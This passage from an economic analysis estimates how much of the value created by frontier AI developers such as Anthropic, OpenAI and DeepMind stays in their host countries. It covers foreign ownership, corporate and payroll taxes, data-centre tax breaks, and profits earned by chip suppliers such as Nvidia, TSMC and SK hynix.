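Other foreign investors may hold more in total, but the size of the private rounds limits how much. The May 2026 round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so its investors together received under 7% of the company. Many of them were American, and $15 billion came from large cloud companies, including Amazon.

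The percentages also depend on which shares one counts. At $83 a share, the outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing also includes shares that don't exist yet, such as those that staff can claim through stock options and those that Amazon could receive by converting notes. Including these brings the total to about 18 billion shares and lowers the founders' portion from 12.5% to about 9%. Most of Anthropic's staff probably live in the United States, so their options should reduce the foreign-owned portion as staff exercise them.

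Some American-held stock may also benefit foreigners. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares in the company, though the pledges are not legally binding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). Together with the Public Benefit Fund, those pledges cover about 16% of the outstanding stock, more than Amazon owns. If much of the money pays for malaria treatment in Africa, for example, that part of the profit will leave the United States even though every donor is American.

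Voting rights do not affect any of these figures. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but has no claim on the profits.

### Tracing ownership through Amazon and Google

Look-through ownership means ownership traced through funds and parent companies to the country of the final owners. If shareholder *i* owns a fraction *s* of a company, and foreigners own a fraction *f* of that shareholder, then

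**foreign share of the company = sum of *s*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ over all shareholders**

For a foreign investor such as GIC, *f* is 1. For an American who holds shares directly, it is 0. Amazon and Google, which together own 28.0% of Anthropic, fall in between. If foreigners own 18.3% of each company, the combined stake adds 5.1 percentage points to Anthropic's foreign ownership. At 32% it adds 9.0 points, and at 35%, 9.8 points.

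Foreigners may own more or less of Amazon and Google than of the average listed company. Index funds hold the two companies in proportion to their market value, but a founder who keeps a large stake leaves fewer shares for other investors.

If Amazon converted all its notes, its stake in the company would rise to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg. Google's stake would then fall to about 12%. Assuming foreign investors own 32% of both Amazon and Google, they would indirectly own 11.4% of the company through those two stakes.

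### The shares that nobody can trace

Buyers in the public offering, staff, venture funds and other unnamed holders own about half of Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company has more than 400 venture investors and that no venture firm owns more than 5%. The final owners are hard to identify even when the investment firm is named. For example, Iconiq, an American investment firm, has a stake worth more than $26 billion, but it invests other people's money, and some of those people may live abroad. Similarly, a Scottish fund manager may be investing for an American pension plan.

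The listing will reveal only a little more about who the owners are. American securities rules require large shareholders and investment managers to report what they hold, but managers do not have to name the savers who invest in their funds.

The best one can do is vary the assumptions. The next table treats the co-founders and the Public Benefit Fund as American, counts GIC's 1% as foreign, and ignores the small stakes of the other companies in the private sale.

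| Foreign part of the untraced half | Anthropic's foreign share if Amazon and Google are 18.3% foreign-owned | If they are 32% foreign-owned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 32% | 22% | 26% |

An estimate of around 20% foreign ownership seems the most reasonable. Foreigners took part in most of the large private funding rounds, but staff hold many of the untraced shares and mostly live in the United States. The choice of estimate has little effect on the host country's total gain. In the invented example, reducing foreign ownership from 26% to 11% would add only about 2.6 units to the country's 45.25.

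### What foreign shareholders paid

A list of current shareholders shows who will receive future profits, but not who gained from the company's success, because later shareholders paid earlier ones, or the company itself, for their shares.

Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by the time of the listing, and its stake was worth $161 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, a gain of $143 billion. GIC's 1% of the outstanding stock was worth about $11 billion, so it gained perhaps $6 billion. The co-founders' shares were worth about $138 billion. Investors in the May 2026 round had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share and were 41% ahead at the offering price, while foreigners who bought at that price had not yet gained anything.

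If $83 was a fair price, it already included the profits investors expected. New shareholders can expect only a normal return, which the accounting identity leaves out. The income above that return has gone to whoever owned the company when expectations rose, and those owners were mostly American, so a foreign share of 20% probably overstates how much of Anthropic's value has left the United States so far.

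The price may be wrong, however. If Anthropic earns far more than investors expected in November 2026, its foreign shareholders will receive their full share of the extra earnings. If it earns far less, they will have overpaid, and the American sellers will keep the difference.

### OpenAI and the other American developers

Less is publicly known about OpenAI's owners. In June 2026 the company said it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held about 27%, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation 26%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, held about 11% by the end of that year. Funding rounds since then have probably changed all of these figures.

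Taken at face value, they suggest that foreigners own more of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Microsoft's stake would account for 5 to 9 percentage points of foreign ownership in OpenAI, depending on which market average is applied to Microsoft. Adding SoftBank brings the total to between 16 and 20 points, before counting any other foreign investor. Anthropic's identified shareholders would account for 6 to 10 points. Some of SoftBank's shareholders are American, which would reduce the difference slightly.

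Google and Meta develop frontier models inside listed companies, so foreigners own part of the profits through ordinary shares. If both companies match the average for listed stock, foreigners own about a third of each. The true figure may be lower because their founders still hold large stakes.

A stock market listing by itself transfers little of a company to foreign owners. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold only about 4% of itself when it raised $75 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. Foreign ownership grows mainly afterwards, as early investors sell and index funds buy.

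### What Americans own abroad

Profits also flow into the United States because Americans own shares in foreign companies. The U.S. Treasury (2026) put those holdings at $15.2 trillion at the end of 2025, up from $12.1 trillion a year earlier. The figure is preliminary and excludes direct investment, as does the Treasury's estimate of foreign holdings in the United States.

The holdings include many companies that supply the AI industry. Americans held $668 billion of shares in Taiwan, home of TSMC, and $360 billion in South Korea, home of Samsung and SK hynix. They held another $598 billion in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These holdings total $1.6 trillion, more than Anthropic's outstanding stock was worth at the offering price, though many of the companies have nothing to do with AI.

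When Anthropic pays for chips that TSMC made, part of TSMC's profit goes to its American shareholders. That part counts toward the share of value the United States captures, but it adds little to what the country gains by hosting Anthropic, since Americans could own TSMC shares just as easily if Anthropic were French.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but all of its profits belong to Alphabet. Google bought the company in 2014, when it was a small research laboratory, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind's shareholders received that payment but had no claim on what the laboratory later produced.

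British residents now share in DeepMind's profits only by owning Alphabet stock. In June 2025, British holders had $2.06 trillion of American equities, which was 1.9% of the U.S. Treasury's total for such equities and about 10% of all foreign holdings. If foreigners own 32% of Alphabet and British holders have about 10% of that, the British share of its profits is about 3.3%. A reasonable range is 2% to 3.5%, and even that may be too high, because London banks hold many shares for clients who live elsewhere.

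Britain therefore keeps 2 or 3 pence of each pound that DeepMind earns for shareholders, while the United States probably keeps at least 65 pence. Britain can still gain from DeepMind's salaries and from any tax it collects on the company's British profits. Selling DeepMind early may have made it more valuable, since Alphabet could pay for far more computing power than a small British company probably could have. But if DeepMind needed the sale to succeed, Britain gave up nearly all the profit in exchange for hosting the research.

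Alphabet's stake in DeepMind is direct investment, so figures for portfolio holdings exclude it. If Britain relied only on a survey like the Treasury's, it would appear to own much more of its AI industry than it does.

### Who owns the leading Chinese developers?

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have very different owners. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. Liang owned most of DeepSeek in early 2025, so nearly all its profits would have stayed in China. New investors may have reduced his stake since then.

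Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and foreign funds own many of its shares. The shares are in a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with Alibaba's operating businesses in China and direct stakes in some of them. Tencent, another large developer, has a similar structure, and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company under South African control.

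This structure makes American ownership of Chinese AI hard to measure. The U.S. Treasury recorded $300 billion of American investment in mainland Chinese shares at the end of 2025, but $2.5 trillion in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman figure includes both shares in companies such as Alibaba and stakes in hedge funds that may own no Chinese stock.

Mainland Chinese investors held $344 billion of American equities in June 2025, about 0.3% of the total, although they may own more through Hong Kong and other financial centres. If those figures are roughly right, very little of American developers' profit goes to China, while Americans who own Alibaba or Tencent shares receive part of what Chinese developers earn.

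## How much tax does the host country collect?

Governments tax a company's profit before its owners receive it. The federal tax rate for American companies is 21%, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together paid the federal government about 6% of their American profits in their latest financial years. Most of the gap is tax they have postponed. Anthropic and OpenAI are making losses and probably owe very little, so for now the government collects more from their staff than from the companies.

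### From revenue to taxable profit

A company pays the 21% on its taxable income, which is roughly

**revenue − running costs − equipment and research − past losses**

Past losses can cancel at most 80% of a year's income, but a company can keep unused losses indefinitely.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, kept the corporate tax rate at 21%. It also made "bonus depreciation" permanent, so companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, and it let them do the same for domestic research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*.

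A company that spends $100 million on AI chips and deducts the full cost immediately cuts its tax by $21 million that year. Under the ordinary schedule for computers, it would save $4.2 million in the first year and the other $16.8 million over the next five. The total is the same, and at an 8% discount rate, getting the saving earlier is worth only about $2.6 million to the company. But a company that increases its chip spending every year postpones more tax each year than comes due from its earlier purchases.

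The United States taxes profit from foreign sales at a lower rate. If a developer owns its model in California and sells subscriptions in Japan, a deduction for foreign-derived income reduces the rate on its profit from those sales to about 14%. *Trump Handouts to Big Tech* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, criticizes the 2025 law for making the lower rate permanent. The law raised the rate slightly, from about 13%, but without it the rate would have risen to more than 16%.

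A separate minimum tax limits some of these savings. Companies with average profits above $1 billion must pay at least 15% of the profit in their financial accounts, after some adjustments. Meta expects to owe this tax from 2025. However, companies can deduct fast depreciation when they calculate the tax, so it does little to offset the write-offs for data centres.

### Why Anthropic may pay little for years

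*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but that about $34 billion of this was a non-cash charge for the rising value of its convertible securities. OpenAI's net loss that year was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss, according to capefearadvisors. Revaluing a company's own securities generally does not reduce its tax, because the company has not paid anyone.

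The operating losses are a better guide. Anthropic lost $3.0 billion in 2024, $8.1 billion in 2025 and about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $12.3 billion in all. If it could deduct exactly that amount and then earned $10 billion a year, it would pay $0.4 billion in the first year, $1.2 billion in the second and the full $2.1 billion in the third.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic already profitable because it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Paying staff in shares also reduces taxable income without using cash.

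The deduction for employee stock could become far larger than the operating losses. Anthropic's employees held $232 billion of its stock when it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). When an employee receives shares as taxable pay, the company can usually deduct their value on that day, even if they were worth much less when it promised them. If employees received $100 billion of the stock this way, the deduction would save Anthropic up to $21 billion in federal tax. The employees would owe more than that, since the top rate on pay is 37%.

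### What the large companies paid

Microsoft's figures come from its *Annual Report* (2026), Alphabet's and Meta's from the *Income Taxes* notes in their annual reports, and Amazon's from PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*.

| Company | Financial year | American profit before tax | Federal tax paid in cash | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $143.6 billion | $13.7 billion | 9.5% |
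| Microsoft | To June 2026 | $103.6 billion | $6.2 billion | 6.0% |
| Meta | 2025 | $79.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 5.2% |
| Amazon | 2025 | $89.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 3.1% |

At a 21% tax rate, the four companies would have paid about $87 billion instead of $27 billion. Amazon paid less than the $7 billion it had paid the year before, although its American profit rose 44.5%.

Other calculations give different rates because they count different taxes and years. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner 2026) calculates that rate by dividing the federal tax Microsoft owed on the year's profits by those profits, whereas cash payments also include tax for other years. Microsoft reports a worldwide rate of 19.4%, which includes state and foreign taxes and tax it expects to pay later. Gardner, who works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank critical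 of corporate tax breaks, attributes two-thirds of Microsoft's federal tax savings to accelerated depreciation. Microsoft's accounts support this, as the future tax it expects to owe because of depreciation rose from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion in a year.

None of these companies reports how much of its profit comes from AI. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their profit from advertising. When they build data centres, they deduct the cost from their advertising profits, which currently reduces the tax they pay. According to Quartz, accelerated depreciation lowered Meta's federal tax by $5 billion, and Meta planned to spend $135 billion on capital projects in 2026.

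Suppliers pay some of the missing tax. When Meta buys chips from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in American AI data centres, Meta deducts the price, but Nvidia's margin is taxable profit. Nvidia paid about $15 billion of income tax worldwide on $84 billion of profit in the year to January 2025, before the new law.

The host country collects no tax on rising share values until the owner sells. If Amazon sold its stake in Anthropic, its gain of about $143 billion would produce $30 billion of federal tax at 21%, but Amazon can put off selling for decades. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Walmart Win Chunk of $65 Billion Trump Tax Cut Windfall* (2026) found that total corporate tax revenue fell by $65 billion a year after the 2025 law passed.

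### Profits booked in other countries

Microsoft paid more tax to Ireland ($6.5 billion) than to the US federal government ($6.2 billion). Its Irish operations centre produced 81% of its foreign profit, or about $50 billion, and Ireland's lower tax rate saved the company $4.3 billion. Gardner reports that Microsoft booked 38% of its 2025 income in Ireland, where it had 3% of its employees.

To shift profit abroad, an American company usually sells or licenses intellectual property, such as the rights to its software, to a foreign subsidiary, which then books the profit from customers abroad. A lower price for those rights leaves more profit overseas. For example, Meta valued the rights it transferred to its international subsidiary in 2010 at about $6.3 billion, but in 2025 the U.S. Tax Court valued them at $7.8 billion. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is seeking another $15.9 billion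 from Meta for 2017–2019 and $28.9 billion from Microsoft for 2004–2013, mostly over such prices. Both companies dispute the claims. An AI developer could do the same with the rights to a new model, whose value is even harder to judge.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens. It compared the profits of foreign-owned and local companies in each country, relative to the wages they paid. Foreign-owned companies were far more profitable than local ones in tax havens, and less profitable in high-tax countries. It estimated that multinationals shifted to havens 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. American multinationals shifted about twice as much as others, relative to their foreign earnings. Without any shifting, profits reported in the United States would have been about 10% higher.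 But the data are from 2015, before the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so companies now have less reason to shift American profits.

Alphabet now books about 90% of its profit in the United States, compared with Microsoft's 62%. The deduction for foreign-derived income saved Alphabet $3.9 billion in tax in 2025. Even with the deduction, the American government collects more by taxing that income at 14% than it would if Alphabet booked the income in Ireland and claimed a credit for the Irish tax.

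Google DeepMind does research for its parent, Alphabet, so its taxable profit in Britain depends heavily on what Alphabet pays for the work. If DeepMind spent £1 billion on research and charged Alphabet 8% more than its costs, it would make a profit of £80 million. At a 25% corporation tax rate, Britain would collect £20 million, however much Alphabet earned from the resulting model.

### Foreign taxes and foreign shareholders

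Some governments tax technology companies' sales instead of their profits. Britain charges a 2% digital services tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. France has a similar tax, while Canada dropped its own in 2025 under American pressure. Governments did not write these taxes with AI in mind, and it is unclear how far they apply to selling access to a model. If they did apply, companies generally could not credit them against their US tax, though they could deduct them as a cost.

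Taxes on cross-border payments can have a similar effect. Alphabet paid Brazil $1.4 billion in income tax in 2025, more than a quarter of all the income tax it paid abroad, mainly because of withholding taxes, according to its accounts.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax, under which large multinationals should pay at least 15% in each country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays less, the country where it operates can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. Because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, the countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parents from the second and third steps, but not the first. Ireland can therefore raise Microsoft's Irish tax to 15%, but if Microsoft pays less than 15% in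 the United States, France cannot collect the difference.

Ireland, not the United States, keeps the extra money. The United States also taxes American companies' foreign profits, but it credits them for most of the tax they have paid elsewhere. In its 2026 tax calculation, Microsoft added $5.1 billion for US tax on foreign profits and subtracted $9.2 billion in foreign tax credits.

Foreign shareholders pay little American tax themselves. A saver in Tokyo who sells Alphabet shares at a profit generally owes the United States nothing, as Rosenthal and Mucciolo explain. The United States taxes dividends paid to foreign shareholders at 30%, which treaties often reduce to 15%, but companies can help shareholders avoid this tax by buying back shares instead.

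A low corporate tax rate costs the country less than it costs the government, because American shareholders receive most of the tax saving. If foreigners own 20% of a company and the government taxes its profit at 21%, American residents and the government together keep 84 cents of each dollar of profit. If the rate falls to 6%, they still keep 81 cents. By contrast, the United States loses the full amount of any tax that the company pays to the Irish government instead of the American one.

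### Tax on staff pay and shares

Employees pay tax on shares they receive as pay just as they do on salary (CalMatters, 2026). In December 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) that stock pay at ten large technology companies produced about $14 billion a year in state income tax withholding, which employers deduct from pay. That was about 13% of the state's total withholding, not counting Anthropic.

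California collected about $1 billion in one-time withholding from Anthropic's listing. At the state's 10.23% withholding rate for stock pay, this implies about $10 billion of taxable pay, only about 4% of what Anthropic's employees held. The federal government would have received roughly $2 billion to $4 billion on the same pay.

California may collect less tax from AI companies' stock market listings, relative to their size, than it did from Meta's. Meta's 2012 listing brought the state about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $104 billion, according to RTTNews' *California poised for tax windfall from SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs*. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives several reasons for the difference. Many employees now owe tax as they earn their shares rather than when the company lists, and some have already sold shares in private sales. Others can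 borrow against their shares instead of selling them. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the earlier gain.

The last method matters most for founders. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimated that the state's billionaires had more than $2 trillion of wealth but paid about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. Anthropic's co-founders may never owe tax on most of their gains, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and donors generally owe no capital gains tax on shares they donate.

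California's tax revenue from stock pay could also disappear quickly. The state's analysts expect more of this revenue from Anthropic, but they warn that the stock market seems to be in a speculative bubble.

None of this tax is an extra gain for the country, because the accounting identity already counts employees' rents before tax.

### Tax on data centres

Data centre owners pay property tax to local governments and would normally pay sales tax on their servers, but most American states waive some or all of the sales tax to attract data centres. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission found that Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. In the five local areas with the most established data centre industries, data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local government revenue.

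A tax exemption may be worthwhile for Virginia if the data centre would otherwise go to Ohio. But the United States gets the data centre either way, so nationally the exemption mostly moves money from a state government to a company's shareholders. A federal tax would avoid this competition between states. By June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed an excise tax on data centres, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Companies might respond to such a tax by building more data centres abroad.

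### Could AI reduce the federal deficit?

AI may bring in more tax by making the rest of the economy more productive. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, gives a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Its productivity forecast uses a simple formula:

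**long-run productivity gain = share of GDP that AI affects × cost saving on that work**

Arnon estimates that AI could do much of the work behind 40% of GDP, but only 23% of this work would be worth automating. Multiplying the two gives about 9% of GDP, which he expects to reach 15% over two decades as the most affected industries grow. He assumes that AI saves about 25% of labour costs on this work at first and 40% later. Because businesses adopt new tools slowly, he projects that productivity and GDP will be only 1.5% higher by 2035.

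On that path, the extra output over the decade totals about $3 trillion, so the government would collect roughly 13 cents of each extra dollar. That is plausible, since federal revenue is usually about 17% of GDP. But the productivity forecast could easily be too low. It relies on studies from 2025 or earlier, when AI tools were much weaker, and it leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. It also leaves out any decline in product quality.

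Very little of the $400 billion depends on hosting AI developers. An American accounting firm that becomes more productive with a French model pays the same extra tax as one that uses Claude.

The estimate could also be too high if AI moves income from wages to profits. Suppose the government collects 30 cents of each extra dollar of wages, including payroll taxes. It would collect 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit at the full corporate rate, and perhaps 4 cents more from shareholders, since only 28% of listed stock was in taxable accounts, according to Rosenthal and Mucciolo. Moving $100 billion from wages to profits would then cost the government about $5 billion a year. If companies paid only 6% on the extra profit, as the four large technology companies did, and reinvested the rest, the government would lose about $24 billion a year.

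Arnon's estimate averages $40 billion a year. Canceling it would take a shift of about $170 billion a year, or half a percent of GDP, at the lower tax rate, and about $800 billion a year at the full rate. The government may eventually collect the postponed tax, but it has to borrow in the meantime.

A shift from wages to profits would also send more income abroad. If foreigners own a third of the companies that gain, they would receive about $26 billion of each $100 billion that shifts, even after the companies pay the full 21% tax.

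## How much of the spending and how many of the jobs stay at home?

Most of a frontier developer's revenue goes to suppliers before there is any profit to tax. Computing cost Anthropic about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue. Rijo reported that the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing under long-term contracts. All three suppliers are American, but they spend much of their money on equipment from Asia and Mexico.

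### Where a developer's money goes

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, which own the data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, describes the companies that supply those data centres.

| Stage | Leading companies | Where they have their headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
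| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell | Taiwan, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, Applied Materials | Netherlands, United States |

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories. TSMC makes the chips on machines from ASML and other toolmakers, and companies such as SK hynix supply the memory that sits beside them. Assemblers then build the chips into server racks, often in Mexico or Vietnam.

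A modern rack holds 72 AI chips and costs about $3 million. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the land, building, power and cooling for each rack cost another $1.5 million. If a rack lasts five years, owning and running it costs about $1.1 million a year. The rack itself accounts for $600,000 of that, and electricity for $105,000. Hardware is therefore more than half the cost of computing.

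Cloud companies charge far more than this. In October 2025, their published prices for a year's use of such a rack ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million, enough to earn back the investment in about a year. Large customers negotiate discounts, so Anthropic presumably pays much less, but whatever margin remains goes to American companies.

### Why imported equipment adds little to GDP

National accounts add up spending and then subtract imports:

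**GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports**

A purchase of foreign equipment is counted in GDP as investment, then subtracted as an import because the equipment was produced abroad. The subtraction does not mean that buying the equipment makes a country poorer.

Suppose an American cloud company imports one rack from Mexico and buys the building, power and cooling systems at home. The next table uses the cost estimates from Carpinelli and colleagues, in millions of dollars. Buying land adds nothing to GDP, because nobody has produced anything.

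| | Cost | Added to US investment | Added to US imports | Added to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Building, power, cooling and other | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Land | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.51 | 4.39 | 3.00 | 1.39 |

American investment rises by $4.4 million, but GDP rises by only $1.4 million, or 31% of what the company spent. The true share may be lower, since some power and cooling equipment is also imported.

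Carpinelli and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole country. They subtracted imports of technology products from American investment in computers, related equipment and software, then calculated how much the remainder added to economic growth in 2025. In the first quarter, technology investment appeared to add more than 1 percentage point to the annual growth rate, but only 0.3 points after subtracting imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that it averaged about 20% of all growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15%.

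They also directly measured the technology industries' output, which includes the services data centres sell as well as the equipment they buy. By that method, these industries added 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of the total.

These figures cover all information technology, because the national accounts do not separate out AI. They also end in September 2025, and spending has grown a great deal since. Goldman Sachs estimates that American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In 2025, imports of computers and parts equaled more than half of investment in information processing equipment. If that ratio still holds for AI hardware, more than $350 billion of the increase pays for foreign production.

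But imported racks also contain American work. Most of the price of a rack from Mexico pays for Nvidia's chips, and most of the price of those chips is Nvidia's margin. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that official statistics may miss some of this income if they do not record it as an American export. If Nvidia received the whole $3 million for the rack and kept 75% of it, its usual gross margin, about $2.2 million would return to the United States. The purchase would then add $3.6 million to American GDP instead of $1.4 million. The $3.6 million is an upper limit because assemblers and other suppliers receive part of the $3 million.

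### Who earned the money on an iPod?

Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick (2007) found the same problem in trade statistics for the iPod, Apple's portable music player. In *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?*, they traced the parts of a model that sold for $299. Its most expensive part was a $73 hard drive from Toshiba, a Japanese company. The display cost about $20, the two main chips $13 together, and final assembly in China about $4. Apple's share was $80, the largest, according to *A Quantified Value of the iPod Design*, a Noise Between Stations blog post about the study.

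In trade statistics, each iPod added $144 to the American deficit with China, although China contributed only about $5 of labour, as Dedrick (2012) explained in a presentation to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Most of the other $139 was the cost of parts that China had imported.

Apple did well because it controlled the design and the brand, and many of its suppliers had competitors. Makers of notebook computers were in a weaker position. Lenovo, a Chinese company, made a margin of $212 on a notebook that sold for $1,479, while American suppliers received $214 for their parts and software. *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, by Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, attributes the difference between Apple's product and Lenovo's partly to bargaining power.

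Frontier developers currently look more like Lenovo than Apple. They sell the finished product but depend on a few suppliers who can charge high prices. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter that its suppliers reported record profits. The developers' position could improve if chips become plentiful and customers remain loyal to particular models.

### Which suppliers earn the rents?

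The closest published figure to a supplier's rent is its operating profit, which is revenue minus the cost of making products, doing research and running the company. The table gives results for July to September 2026, except for Nvidia, whose quarter ended on 25 October.

| Company | Headquarters | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
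| SK hynix | South Korea | $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $46.7 billion | $27 billion | 59% |

AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports Nvidia's operating profit, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its gross margin of 74.8%. The SK hynix figures are from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026), and the TSMC figures are from 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, a Chinese news report.

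Nvidia earned 46% of the three companies' combined operating profit, and the two Asian companies earned 54%. These profits don't overlap, because Nvidia's is what remains after it has paid for manufacturing and memory. Adding the American cloud companies and Micron to the table would raise the American share, while adding Samsung and ASML would lower it. Still, the invented example's assumption that half of worker and supplier rents go to the host country looks reasonable for the United States.

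Part of TSMC's profit is the normal return on its investments rather than rent. It planned to spend $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. Nvidia needs much less capital, so more of its profit is probably rent. About a third of TSMC's revenue also came from phones, cars and other products outside high-performance computing.

The clearest sign of rent is at SK hynix, where quarterly revenue rose by 328% in a year and operating profit by 632%. These percentages imply that revenue grew by about 80 trillion won and costs by only 8 trillion, so roughly 90% of the extra revenue became profit. Operating profit for the quarter was about $54 billion higher than a year earlier, a pace of $217 billion a year. That is more than American consumers' yearly surplus from AI, which is $183 billion according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' latest survey. SK hynix's shareholders received less than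 the operating figure suggests, because net profit was 39.8 trillion won against an operating profit of 83.3 trillion (SK hynix, 2026).

Some of that money comes from people who aren't buying AI. Memory makers have moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which leaves less ordinary memory for laptops and phones. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to the Korean news report *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). An American who pays more for a laptop as a result loses what the memory maker gains. In the accounting identity, that loss is a harmful spillover at home.

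High margins should attract competition and new factories, but not soon. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and has already sold more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories and has committed $265 billion to a site in Arizona. Chips made there will count towards American GDP, but the profit will still belong to TSMC's shareholders, some of whom are American.

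### What Taiwan and South Korea gain

The effect on the suppliers' home countries already appears in national statistics. South Korea exported $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Semiconductor exports rose by 265% to $63.0 billion, more than half of the total. Part of that increase came from higher prices, which bring in more money without using more workers or machines.

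Taiwan's GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 14.4% larger than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output*, 2026). In late November the government raised its forecast for full-year growth from 11.05% to 13.28%, which would be the fastest since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). A Taiwanese research institute cautions that AI-related suppliers are receiving most of the gains (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

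Taiwan's economy is only about 3% as large as that of the United States, so growth of 13% in Taiwan is worth about as many dollars as growth of 0.4% in the United States. Relative to its size, though, Taiwan gains far more from AI than any country that hosts frontier developers, even though none of the leading developers are based there.

China has its own AI developers but also buys heavily from its neighbours. South Korea's exports to China rose by 154% to $30.6 billion in November, more than the $26.2 billion it sold to the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Those exports include chips, some of which probably end up in electronics that China sells abroad, so the figure does not measure how much Chinese AI developers spend on Korean memory.

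Supplier rents also add little to what a country gains from hosting AI developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been based in Canada, they would still have bought Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have received about the same profit from those sales.

### Data centres that American companies build abroad

Roughly half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, according to estimates cited by Carpinelli and colleagues. American cloud companies own much of the rest, although companies such as Alibaba and Tencent own a substantial part in China. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in the year to June 2025, more than half of it in the United States, leaving up to $40 billion for other countries.

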